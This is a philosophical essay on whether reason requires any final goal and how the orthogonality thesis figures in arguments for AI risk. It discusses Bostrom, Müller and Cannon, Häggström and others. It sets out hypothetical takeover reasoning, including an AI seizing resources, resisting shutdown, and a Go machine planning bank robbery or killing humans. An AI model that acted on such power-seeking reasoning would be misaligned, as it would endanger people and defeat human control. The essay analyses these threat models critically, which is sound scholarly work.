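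On Monday the man would pay $10 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay another $10 to move it back. He would end up with his original appointment and $20 less. Someone who thinks final ends are never open to rational criticism could still criticise him for making plans that keep undoing each other.

Street defended the hedonist in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), where she calls people like him "ideally coherent eccentrics". The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarises her case and tries to answer it. Street agrees that a man whose concerns change at midnight is in conflict with himself. She therefore imagines Indy, who is always indifferent to Tuesday pain, including on Tuesdays, so nobody can make money by moving his appointments back and forth.

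Street thinks that Indy stops looking irrational once we picture him in detail. Perhaps some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle, so that on Tuesdays he notices pain but remains calm, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals. In the ordinary sense, he may not be suffering on those days.

The post's author replies that this changes the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. His preference may therefore just be to have his pain when it won't bother him, which is perfectly sensible and has nothing to do with Tuesdays as such.

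To remove this complication, the author offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. On Tuesday, the machine would make him suffer intensely while believing it is Wednesday, so his usual detachment wouldn't start. On Wednesday, it would make him suffer only moderately. If Indy picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original hedonist.

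This test identifies the disagreement well, but I don't think it settles the matter, because Street could accept that Indy picks Tuesday. On her general position, as Walden (2018) describes it in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, what an agent has reason to do depends on the values the agent happens to start with, and someone who can coherently and self-consciously remain indifferent to Tuesday pain has no reason to avoid it. Indy will scream in the machine, but his considered view is that screaming on a Tuesday doesn't count. For Parfit, the pain that makes him scream is itself a reason to avoid it.

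Most people side with Parfit about this version of the case. Street can explain why, since she argued in earlier work that natural selection shaped what people value. Creatures that evolved to fear future pain would find Indy absurd whether or not he was ignoring a reason. What the case shows therefore depends on whether an intuition with that history is good evidence, and more examples like Indy's won't settle that.

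If Parfit is right about the hedonist, the permission claim is false, because Indy's goals are consistent but reason forbids them. The normative claim could still be true, because the rule Indy breaks might only be that people who care about their own pain must not care less about it on arbitrary days. An agent that cared only about paperclips would never break that rule.

### The case for leaving ends alone

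Street's defence of Indy is close to instrumentalism about reason, the Humean view that people can be criticised as irrational for their means and inconsistencies but never for their final ends. An instrumentalist can still criticise much of what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic but has mistaken a bottle of petrol for gin. If her reasons depend on her desires and the actual facts, she has no reason to drink what is in the glass. A man who wants above all to be healthy, but lights a cigarette out of habit, also acts against his reasons.

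The view does need a source of reasons, however. If reason only passes support from ends to means, the ends must get their support from somewhere else. Instrumentalists usually say it comes from desires. On this desire-based theory, people have reason to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest desires for things they want for their own sake. Way (2012) points out in *Rationality, instrumental* that if rational action is only a matter of taking suitable means, it isn't always rational to be moral.

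In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay quotes Hume's classic argument from the *Treatise* that reason cannot correct our ends. According to Hume, reason discovers truth and falsehood. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being some way, but a desire doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false and reason has nothing in it to correct.

The argument assumes that only falsehoods can be contrary to reason, which an opponent will deny. It also proves more than most instrumentalists want, because a decision to ignore the best means to your goal isn't true or false either, and so couldn't be contrary to reason.

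A better argument is that instrumentalism explains why reasons matter to the people who have them. If you want to catch a train and someone tells you to leave now, it is obvious why you should care. Finlay writes that failing to satisfy a desire always matters "to that desire itself". A reason that applied to people regardless of what they wanted would have to matter to them in some other way, and it is hard to say how. Finlay notes that Jean Hampton, who defended such reasons, described their authority as "metaphysically occult".

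This is an advantage, but it isn't a proof. Some facts might be reasons even if no one can explain why in simpler terms, and an opponent will say that the awfulness of agony is one such fact.

### Reasons that hold whatever you want

On a value-based theory, the ends that people have reason to pursue depend on what is valuable, not on what they desire. The madman then has no reason to start a nuclear war, however much he wants one. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon are the best-known recent defenders of such views.

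Parfit's main argument in *On What Matters* (2011) again uses pain. Suppose a man knows that he will be in agony next week and, after thinking about it clearly, has no desire now to avoid it. According to a theory that bases reasons on present desires, he has no reason to avoid it unless the agony would interfere with something he does want. Parfit thought it obvious that he does have a reason, which is what the agony will be like.

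A defender of the desire-based theory could count the man's future desires, since next week he will badly want the agony to stop. But he doesn't care now about what he will want then, so he would have a reason that doesn't depend on anything he currently cares about. The alternative is to accept that he has no reason to avoid the agony, as Street would if the man's indifference were fully coherent. Many people find that hard to believe, and I think it is the most serious objection to the theory.

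Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that wanting something usually involves seeing some feature of it as a reason. A woman who wants to visit a friend in hospital is thinking about her friend's loneliness, and would probably find it odd to give her own desire as the reason for going.

This seems true of ordinary motivation, but Street can accept most of it. Walden explains that Street distinguishes valuing from merely wanting something, such as a doughnut. Valuing includes experiencing some facts as counting in favour of others. For example, the fact that a friend once lent you her car may seem to count in favour of helping her now. Street thinks these experiences make things valuable, whereas Scanlon thinks they are ways of noticing reasons that are already there. They would disagree about whether the friend's loneliness is a reason for someone who could never see it as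 one.

Even if Scanlon is right about that, reason may not require anything of every agent, because reasons can be outweighed. There may be reasons to care about music, mathematics, whales and the history of Portugal, but nobody has time for all of them, and a person who neglects whales isn't necessarily making a mistake. To refute the normative claim, a value-based theorist has to find a goal that every agent has strong enough reason to adopt that lacking it is a mistake.

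Avoiding your own agony isn't quite a goal of that kind, because some agents may be unable to feel pain. Preventing agony in general is a better candidate, since it would give even a paperclip maximiser that can't feel pain something to care about. But moving from "my agony gives me a reason" to "anyone's agony gives everyone a reason" requires a further argument.

### Goals that come with being an agent

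Kantians try to find required goals without assuming that values exist independently of agents. They look for a commitment that everybody takes on simply by acting. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), argues roughly as follows:

1. When you act, you have to see the action as yours, rather than as something that the impulses inside you brought about.
2. You can do this only if you act on principles that stay the same from one occasion to the next. Otherwise each impulse just takes its turn.
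3. Your principles come from identities that you value, such as being a doctor or somebody's mother.
4. You need identities like these because you are a human being who reflects and needs reasons to act. Valuing them therefore commits you to valuing your own humanity.
5. Reasons are by nature things that people can share, so you must also value the humanity of others.

Alan Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) relies more directly on contradiction. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good. Nobody can pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard these as necessary and claim a right to them. Because each agent makes this claim solely as an agent with purposes, they must grant the same right to every other agent or contradict themselves.

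If either argument works, every consistent set of goals includes concern for others. The stamp collector's goals would look consistent only until someone spelled out what collecting stamps commits her to. A Kantian could then accept the permission claim as worded and still reject the normative claim.

The later steps in both arguments are the weakest. A paperclip maximiser seems to satisfy Korsgaard's demand for a constant principle very well, since it always does whatever makes the most paperclips. It is much less clear why the maximiser would have to value its own rational nature for its own sake, let alone anyone else's. Similarly, Gewirth's agent needs freedom but may not have to believe that it has a right to it, just as a chess player who needs her queen can try to keep it without believing that she has a right to it.

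David Enoch (2006) objects to the whole approach in *Agency, shmagency*. He imagines someone who hears that nobody can be an agent without certain aims and answers, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever aim the Kantian says all agents must have. The rules of chess forbid moving a rook diagonally, but they only bind people who have some reason to play chess. Enoch thinks that the rules of agency likewise bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and that the rules themselves can't supply that reason.

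Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that you can't stop being an agent while you consider whether agency is worthwhile, because weighing reasons is part of what agents do. Chess is different, since you can stop playing while you consider whether it is worthwhile. Even a person deciding whether to end her own life is looking for a good enough reason and working out the means. So a shmagent who demands a reason to be an agent is already acting as one.

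That is a good answer to anyone who actually asks the question. But *New Shmagency Worries* (2019) argues that it overlooks shmagents who are already outside agency when they consider whether to enter. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* gives the Kantians a different reply by suggesting that agency could give agents genuine reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. For example, a woman may have obligations because she is somebody's daughter, even though she never had a reason to become one.

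The Kantians still need "agent" to mean the same thing throughout their argument. Nobody can escape agency while arguing, but only in the fairly thin sense of asking for reasons, giving them and acting on them. Korsgaard derives the value of humanity from a much richer kind of agency, which someone could do without even if they couldn't escape the thin kind.

The normative claim is about "every agent", so its scope depends on what counts as an agent. Ferrero uses the word for beings that can appreciate reasons and take part in giving and asking for them. A machine that only forecasts outcomes and picks the one with the most paperclips might not be an agent in his sense. If so, a Kantian could show that reason requires a certain goal of every agent in Ferrero's sense without showing anything about that machine. Anyone who argues for or against the normative claim should therefore say which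 agents it covers.

Walden suggests that some requirements may come from neither agency in general nor a person's particular desires. For example, people who grow up with queues usually join the end of the line without weighing the benefits of waiting their turn, much as they follow the grammar of their own language. Walden argues that such habits of mind can help determine what a person has reason to do. But he accepts that they vary between people, so they couldn't provide a goal that reason requires of everyone.

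### Is taking the means a demand of reason?

Kantians also have an argument against instrumentalists that doesn't depend on the details of agency. Instrumentalists say that you ought to take the means to your ends, whatever they are. That "ought" doesn't seem to come from any particular desire, so it looks like a requirement of reason. If there is one requirement of reason that doesn't depend on desires, it is unclear why there couldn't be others.

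Finlay's answer is that reason doesn't issue this command either. He thinks that a genuine command of reason must pass two tests. It must be possible to disobey, because a rule that nobody can break doesn't guide anyone. It must also be so clearly reasonable that nobody could intelligibly challenge it. He then tries to write down the supposed command and keeps running into trouble:

| Version of the rule | What goes wrong |
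|---|---|
| If you desire an end, you ought to do anything that is a means to it | You may be unable to do it or have no idea that it would work, and there may be ten other ways |
| If you desire an end, you ought to do what you believe is the only means you can manage | The only way to get your wife a sapphire ring may be to steal one |
| You ought either to try to take that means or to stop desiring the end | Someone who thinks that only slaughtering half the world would bring peace doesn't have to stop valuing peace |
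| If you intend an end, you ought either to intend that means or to stop intending the end | Nobody can break the rule |

The last version is reasonable, but Finlay argues that this is because it is a logical truth. Suppose you intend to find the kitten on a dark floor so that you won't step on it, and you believe the only way is to turn on the light. You intend to turn on the light, because that is now your plan for finding the kitten, but you don't intend to startle the fish, even though the light will do that too. If you didn't intend to turn on the light, you wouldn't really intend to find the kitten.

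The obvious counterexample is a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. Finlay thinks the smoker has dropped the resolution, perhaps for a new one about tomorrow. He may still wish he didn't smoke, but that isn't an intention to stop. Joseph Raz, another sceptic about this supposed norm, thinks guilt and conflict can show that a person still has the end. Finlay replies that people can feel guilty about not doing things they only wanted to do or thought they should have decided to do.

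Finlay's account is less convincing about intentions that someone isn't actively thinking about. A man can intend for months to go to a wedding in Lisbon without thinking about it much. Suppose he knows that he has to post his passport form today, but he spends the day in a rage about something else and doesn't post it. It seems natural to say that he intended to go all along and failed to do what going required. Finlay suggests that this may be a failure of memory, or that the man didn't really intend to go at that moment. He also allows that it might be a real violation, though of a different kind from the standard examples.

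Most philosophers think that people can be incoherent in this way, but they disagree about what is wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a woman who knows that she ought to give up her plan to kill her boss, but instead decides to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to carry it out. Her decision removes one incoherence, but it would be strange to say that she had a reason to make it. Raz concludes that such incoherence only shows that a person's capacities aren't working properly. Michael Bratman thinks there is a reason to avoid it, because being coherent is part of governing yourself. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's doubts as part of a wider doubt about whether anyone has a reason to be coherent at all.

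Even if the Kantians are right that reason commands us to take the means to our ends or give up the ends, it doesn't follow that reason requires any final goal. A torturer can obey that command as easily as a nurse can. The command would show that reason can command something, which removes one general objection to required goals, but someone would still have to find a required goal. If Finlay is right and reason commands nothing, then it doesn't require any final goal, and the normative claim is true.

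Finlay still uses the word "ought", which in his view always presupposes some end. Someone watching a crime documentary can say that the murderer should have used a gun without approving of murder or believing that reason demanded a gun. The speaker is only commenting on what would have served the murderer's end. Similarly, someone can say that the paperclip agent from the steel example ought to build the factory, meaning only that the factory will lead to more paperclips than the hospital.

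This is why the dispute about norms doesn't affect whether an agent chooses effective means. To judge the agent's choices, an observer needs to know its goal, its options, and what would happen if it took each one. If the paperclip agent regularly picks options like the factory, it is good at choosing ways to make paperclips, and Parfit, Street, Korsgaard and Finlay could all agree about that.

An agent can also have this skill without accepting a norm. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a version of a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. If someone has goals but never acts on them, giving him the extra goal of taking the means to his goals wouldn't help, because he wouldn't act on that one either. He lacks a working disposition to get from ends to means, and a machine could have that disposition without any opinion about whether it ought to.

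## How to find which claim the argument for AI risk uses

People who argue that AI is dangerous often list "orthogonality" as a premise without saying whether they mean the descriptive or the normative claim. A reader can find out which one an argument uses by writing out its premises, replacing "orthogonality" with each claim in turn, and checking whether the conclusion follows.

Here is a short version of the case for AI risk:

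1. People may build AIs that are far more capable than themselves and that they cannot control.
2. Orthogonality.
3. A capable AI with almost any final goal would find it useful to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. So a highly capable AI could pursue its goals in a way that is disastrous for humanity.

Line 3 is roughly what Bostrom calls the instrumental convergence thesis. The argument needs this line because a strange goal can sound harmless. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It would have no hostility toward anyone, but it could calculate more digits with more computers, so in many situations it would have a reason to take every resource it could reach and to remove anyone who might get in the way.

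The argument works when line 2 is the descriptive claim. If agents with almost any final goal can exist and reason well about how to reach it, then some possible AIs are highly intelligent and don't care about people at all. Such an AI could have a reason to take what people need to live, and people might be unable to stop it.

With the normative claim in line 2, the argument has a gap. If there is no final goal that reason requires every agent to have, an AI that ignored human welfare might not be making a mistake of reason. But it doesn't follow that any AI will ignore human welfare. Perhaps every AI that people know how to build comes to care about people because of how minds learn.

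One way to check which claim the argument uses is to imagine a world where reason requires every agent to care about suffering, but engineers can still build a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser is irrational in that world, but people who live near its factories are in as much danger as they would be if its goal were reasonable.

In the other world, reason permits every goal, but some fact about how minds work prevents anyone from building a highly capable AI unless its goals are harmless to pursue. Nobody there has to fear a cruel superintelligence, because nobody can build one. Nobody can build the pi calculator either, since pursuing its goal isn't harmless. The danger therefore depends on which AIs people can build, whether or not reason permits their goals.

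The argument for AI risk doesn't need the whole descriptive claim. Suppose half of all goals, including making paperclips, were impossible for a highly intelligent mind to have. The claim that such a mind can have almost any goal would be false, but people would still be in danger if some of the remaining goals were harmful and an AI might end up with one of them.

For this reason, some objections to the thesis weaken the argument for AI risk less than they seem to. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values. But an AI whose intelligence had partly shaped its values could still have harmful ones. The link between intelligence and values would make people safe only if it were strong and led to good values.

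Another objection concerns how an AI would acquire a bad goal. Bostrom suggested that an agent could pursue any course of action if it had a strong enough standing desire to do so. *The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* replies that developers can't program values into an AI directly. They train it and get whatever develops. That is a fair description of AI development, but the case for AI risk only requires that an AI end up with a harmful goal, even by accident. The same difficulty would also stop developers from programming in a good goal. The objection would be reassuring only if someone showed that training tends to produce AIs that act on moral reasons.

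### The charge that "intelligence" changes meaning

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning it might lead to human extinction.

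The words "can go with" show that the second premise is the descriptive claim. But when Müller and Cannon explain Bostrom's thesis, they add that "any goal is as good as any other". That is the equal-worth claim, which Bostrom didn't make in the passage they are explaining. He wrote only that artificial minds could have goals as bizarre as counting grains of sand. Their two-premise argument works just as well without the addition.

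Müller and Cannon's main objection is that the premises use "intelligence" in two senses. People who predict superintelligence mean something like human intelligence but much more of it, which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. Those who defend the orthogonality thesis mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if each has its own sense, but the premises then don't combine to support the conclusion. So they try using a single sense throughout.

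Müller and Cannon first consider general intelligence, and they doubt that it can be combined with any goal. People often think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could wonder what the point was and stop. Müller and Cannon argue that a mind that greatly exceeds human abilities should be able to do this too.

Müller and Cannon then consider whether the argument works if "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level, is extremely good at reaching its goal but is not a threat to anyone. A program of this kind has no information about the world beyond the board. To explain how such a machine could become dangerous, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that starts thinking about its electricity supply and its opponents' psychology. Müller and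 Cannon reply that a machine able to think beyond the game in this way has the wider sort of intelligence. They see no reason why it would think about everything except whether its goal is worth pursuing.

They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. This example helps their argument less than they suggest, because the general still wants to win the war and has only revised an instrumental goal. They need an example of a general who thinks about the war and decides that the other side ought to win.

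### Fourteen thoughts of a Go machine

Müller and Cannon use a vastly improved AlphaGo to illustrate the problem. They list some thoughts that are accessible to the machine on the standard picture of AI risk and some that are not. The last column below groups the thoughts by subject.

| Thought | Accessible? | What kind of thought it is |
|---|---|---|
| I can win by bribing the human, so I will rob a bank to pay her | Yes | A plan for winning |
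| I can't win if I am turned off | Yes | A fact |
| The more I dominate the world, the better my chances | Yes | A forecast |
| I should kill all humans, because that would help me win | Yes | Advice about how to win |
| Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery | No | A value judgement |
| I am responsible for my actions | No | A value judgement, at least in part |
| Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, who might suffer and have their rights violated | No | A forecast and a value judgement |
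| Other things equal, killing all humans has negative utility | No | A value judgement |
| Other things equal, it is better to keep a promise | No | A value judgement |
| Stabbing the human would hurt her, so other things equal I should avoid it | No | A fact and a value judgement |
| Some things are more important than my winning at Go | No | A value judgement |
| Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones | No | A value judgement, but also useful advice about how to win |
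| Some goals are better than others | No | A value judgement |
| The most overall utility is better than the least | No | A value judgement |

Müller and Cannon think the line between the thoughts accessible to a machine and the others is arbitrary, and the line they draw partly is. A machine that can plan to rob a bank must be able to predict that stabbing somebody hurts, if only because injured people call the police. It could also work out that inconsistent goals would make it lose games.

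But defenders of the descriptive claim don't have to draw the line there. They can say that the machine can learn every fact on the list and follow any advice that helps it win, including the advice about killing humans, where "should" only means that following it would improve the machine's chances. The machine may still have no tendency to act on the rest. This line separates what helps a Go player win from what doesn't, so it isn't arbitrary.

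### Could relativism rescue the argument?

Müller and Cannon also look for an extra premise that would repair the argument. They consider a form of relativism on which no goal is better than any other. If that were true, a machine would have nothing to discover by thinking about its goals, so even a generally intelligent machine might have any goal.

Müller and Cannon think that anyone who makes this assumption and warns about human extinction would have to add that extinction is a risk only according to their own ethics, that it might be a good outcome according to somebody else's, and that the two of them couldn't even discuss who was right. They say that people who argue for AI risk have neither stated this assumption nor defended it.

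The argument for AI risk doesn't need to assume relativism, because relativism wouldn't be enough to show that machines are dangerous. Even if no goal is better than any other, machines could still change their goals all the time. People take up the guitar and later drop it without believing they have discovered a truth about its value. A reflective machine could change its goals in the same way, and if such machines always became harmless, there would be nothing to fear from them.

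The argument could also succeed if relativism were false. Suppose that saving lives really is better than winning at Go, but the machine never comes to believe this, or believes it and isn't moved. The machine would be just as dangerous. The substitution test gives the same result for this proposed repair as before, because a claim about the worth of goals can't replace a claim about what a machine will do.

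Müller and Cannon consider a machine that sees that its goal is wrong but lacks the motivation to change it. They suggest that anyone who adds this premise no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But such a machine would be an instance of the thesis, since it would combine great intelligence with a bad goal. They seem to miss this because they take the thesis to deny any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's wording doesn't deny such a relation, and an AI could reflect on its goal at length and still keep it.

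They also ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. That is a different case, because a machine that isn't motivated by moral beliefs can still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the argument a few months later. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, starts from a passage in which Müller and Cannon list four things that someone might say about a superintelligent AI and its goals:

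| What someone might say | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligence can do anything that a human mind can do |
| It can reflect on them but wouldn't | It probably would sometimes, but how often is an open question and may depend on its design |
| It would reflect on them but never revise them | Nearly true, apart from special situations such as bargaining with another AI |
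| It would revise them but not act on the new ones | False, because an AI's goals are by definition whatever it acts to achieve |

The argument depends almost entirely on the third row. Häggström defends it with the reasoning behind Gandhi's refusal of the pill. That reasoning works best for an agent with a definite goal, and Häggström accepts that people often lack one. He suspects that people are flexible because they don't know what they want, and he compares the machine's single-mindedness to that of a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose.

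He answers the complaint about accessible thoughts by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A thought is accessible in the first sense if the machine can consider whether it is true, and in the second if the machine can also come to accept it. All fourteen thoughts are accessible in the first sense, but greater intelligence doesn't make every thought easier to accept. For example, a clever machine is less likely than a stupid one to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false.

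Häggström then suggests that the machine might reject "killing all humans has negative utility" because the sentence is false for the machine. If "utility" means the number of Go games won, and killing everyone doesn't change that number, then the utility of killing everyone is zero. But Müller and Cannon obviously didn't mean Go wins by "utility", and a machine that can predict human speech would know that.

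He has a better answer for someone who uses "negative utility" in a sense that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as more violations of the Ten Commandments or a lower total of pleasure minus suffering in the world. The machine could then accept that killing everyone has negative utility and still go on with its plan, because it cares about Go and not about the Ten Commandments. So besides distinguishing considering a thought from accepting it, we also need to distinguish accepting it from being moved by it.

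The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch to it. Häggström replied that a machine that did this had never had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier, then do that instead".

In his paper he concedes that there is "a bit of circularity" in this. By treating the machine as a true paperclip maximiser, he assumes that a mind so intelligent can hold such a goal permanently, which is the point in dispute. If there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, no such mind could exist, and relabelling the goals of the machines that switched wouldn't change that. Lindenfors could accept the new label and say that every superintelligence has a goal with an escape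 clause, and that people are safe because of it.

### What survives on each side

The argument for AI risk seems able to use "intelligence" in one sense throughout, despite the charge that the word changes meaning. The word can mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing how to reach a goal in every area of life, including predicting what moral philosophers will say. An AI far better than people at all of this might well escape their control, and it makes sense to ask whether the same skill can go with almost any goal. Both premises are then about the same thing, and the argument is valid for a modest conclusion about what could happen.

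Häggström goes further and suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. That doesn't establish the claim, since the ability to compare final goals might serve an agent's goals in most situations but undermine them in others. The argument for AI risk doesn't depend on this stronger claim, however.

Even if the charge about words is set aside, Müller and Cannon can still make a serious objection to the second premise by arguing that any mind with such broad skill would reconsider its final goal. Human beings are evidence that some such minds do, but not that all possible minds must. The descriptive claim only requires that, for each goal, at least one possible mind with this skill wouldn't reconsider it.

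A mind that reconsiders its goals also will not necessarily be good to people. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, and that a superintelligence might come to agree, though they add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. And if a machine examines its goal only after taking over the world, it will already have done most of the damage.

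Häggström has shown that an agent with a settled goal usually has no reason to change it. It doesn't follow that machines will keep their goals when they reflect on them, because that also depends on whether the AIs people actually build will have settled goals.

Müller and Cannon's conclusion is also milder than it sounds, because they accept that a highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage, perhaps enough to count as a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They deny that this danger has anything to do with a singularity, but that difference might not matter much to someone who wants to know whether to worry about AI.

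### From "could" to "probably will"

Häggström ends by arguing that there is a risk because nobody can be certain that intelligent machines would discover and obey moral truths. The chance that they wouldn't is therefore above zero, and a risk is a nonzero chance that something will go wrong.

That is a fair reply to someone who says there is no risk at all, but a nonzero chance could be one in a billion. Häggström says he doesn't mean a tiny chance. He estimates about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years. He gets that figure from arguments he makes elsewhere, and he couldn't have got it from the orthogonality thesis.

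A simple formula shows why:

P(disaster) = P(built) × P(harmful goal | built) × P(people can't stop it | built with a harmful goal)

The argument for AI risk depends on the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, the chance that it has a goal that is harmful to pursue, and the chance that people then fail to stop it. The descriptive claim bears only on the second chance. It removes just one reason for setting that chance to zero, namely that anything so intelligent would have to be good.

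Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two people agree that the first and last terms are each 0.5. One thinks that training usually works and puts the middle term at 0.02. The other thinks that it usually fails and puts the term at 0.6. Their estimates of disaster are 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5% and 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%. The second estimate is thirty times the first, even though both people can fully accept the orthogonality thesis.

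Bostrom warned in his fourth footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal". The thesis also doesn't show that a superintelligence is likely to end up with a bad goal. He concludes only that we "cannot blithely assume" a superintelligence will have the values people associate with wisdom.

But Bostrom also says that a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. This is an engineering claim that the orthogonality thesis does not support. He mentions other ways to predict an AI's goals, such as considering what its designers are trying to build and how competent they are, or whether they copied it from a human brain. These might lead to more optimistic predictions.

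The Effective Altruism Forum post that accuses people worried about AI of shifting between claims is about this step. Someone who believes that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated can easily conclude that, because friendly goals are a tiny fraction of all goals, a superintelligence will almost certainly be hostile.

That last inference would be reasonable if developers chose an AI's goal at random, but they don't. A pharmacist could in principle put any powder in any bottle, and most powders wouldn't help the patient, but finding out how often pharmacists poison people requires studying pharmacies. Similarly, finding out how likely an AI is to have a harmful goal requires studying how developers build AIs.

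It isn't clear how common the slide is. In the post's poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 readers chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and the results mostly show that the name "orthogonality" is easy to misread.

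Yudkowsky's premise of "implementation dependence" comes closer to what the case for AI risk needs. This is the claim that the methods people could really use to develop AI are varied enough to produce both AIs with good values and AIs without them. He treats it as the core of the argument that making AI safe is both necessary and possible. The claim is still descriptive, but it concerns the methods within human reach rather than every mind that could exist. It doesn't give a probability either, but it points to the evidence that could provide one.

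### Checking some recent versions of the argument

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, draws a much stronger conclusion than "could". As quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, the book claims that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The mention of techniques matters because no claim about which minds are possible could support this conclusion by itself.

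*Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the book's online supplement, makes the descriptive claim that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any ultimate goal. It also makes a separate claim about training, that in practice, at least with current methods, superintelligences can end up with an enormous variety of goals that researchers find hard to predict or shape.

The page describes an AI that cares about many strange things, none of which it could best achieve by keeping today's humans "happy and alive and free". Adding the normative claim would not change this story, because the AI takes over whether or not it is irrational to care about those things. But without the claim about what current methods produce, we could no longer use the story to predict what will probably happen. According to the page, a smarter-than-human AI could care deeply about people. A critic of the book would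 therefore do better to argue about training than about orthogonality.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a shorter statement of the danger in *AGI Ruin*. It lists orthogonality as one of three sources of the danger and words it as a claim about what is possible "in principle". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also starts with orthogonality, and concludes from it that nobody should expect intelligence by itself to make an AI share human values. It then lists at least five more considerations, including the difficulty of saying what humanity wants, the possibility that training produces a different goal from the one developers specified, and a race between companies that leaves little time for research. Most of the argument that disaster is likely rests on these further considerations.

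The same is true of the argument that AIs would seek power. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the orthogonality thesis to be the most modest form of the descriptive claim, that great skill at choosing means to an end "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goal. The paper treats the thesis as one significant premise among several, and notes that researchers still lack a satisfactory general formal argument that power is useful for almost any goal.

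*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for AI risk needs a strong version of instrumental convergence and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If that is right, line 3 of the argument lacks adequate support while line 2 is unaffected, and a reader who examined only orthogonality would miss the problem.

Some writers say explicitly when they move from "could" to "probably will". Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity* first says that AI systems might end up aiming to defeat humanity. It then says it is making a stronger claim, that disaster is likely by default if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems and nobody takes specific countermeasures. This makes it easy to see that the stronger claim needs evidence about those methods.

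### Where normative claims do come in

Calling an outcome "disastrous" adds a value judgement to the purely descriptive prediction that an AI will kill everyone. Someone who thought human extinction would be good could accept all the predictions without alarm. So the case for AI risk needs at least the premise that the outcome would be bad.

The argument for AI risk doesn't need the premise that reason requires every agent to think human extinction would be bad. Someone can believe that the paperclip maximiser isn't irrational and still be horrified by it, just as people can think that a coherent Caligula is evil. Only the claim that all goals have equal worth poses a problem for the argument, and even someone who held that claim could say that extinction would be bad for humans.

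Häggström, for example, is highly sceptical of moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants, but he says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the usual realist picture but says he is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong.

Normative questions come up again when someone chooses an AI's goals. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose pleasure is the only thing that matters morally, and more of it is always better. The best thing an AI could do would then be to turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement for this, so we would all die.

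Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people would let the AI use almost the whole accessible universe to produce pleasure and keep one galaxy, the Milky Way, for themselves. A hundred billion galaxies would be used for pleasure, so the reserve would be about a billionth of one percent of the total. Humans and other animals could flourish there for billions of years.

Even this small sacrifice is a mistake if pleasure is all that matters, since one galaxy could hold an enormous amount of it. But if other things matter too, giving away the rest of the universe might be a terrible mistake. Facts about which minds are possible can't settle whether pleasure is all that matters. The descriptive claim implies only that people might have the choice, because if almost any goal can be combined with great intelligence, either of these goals can be.

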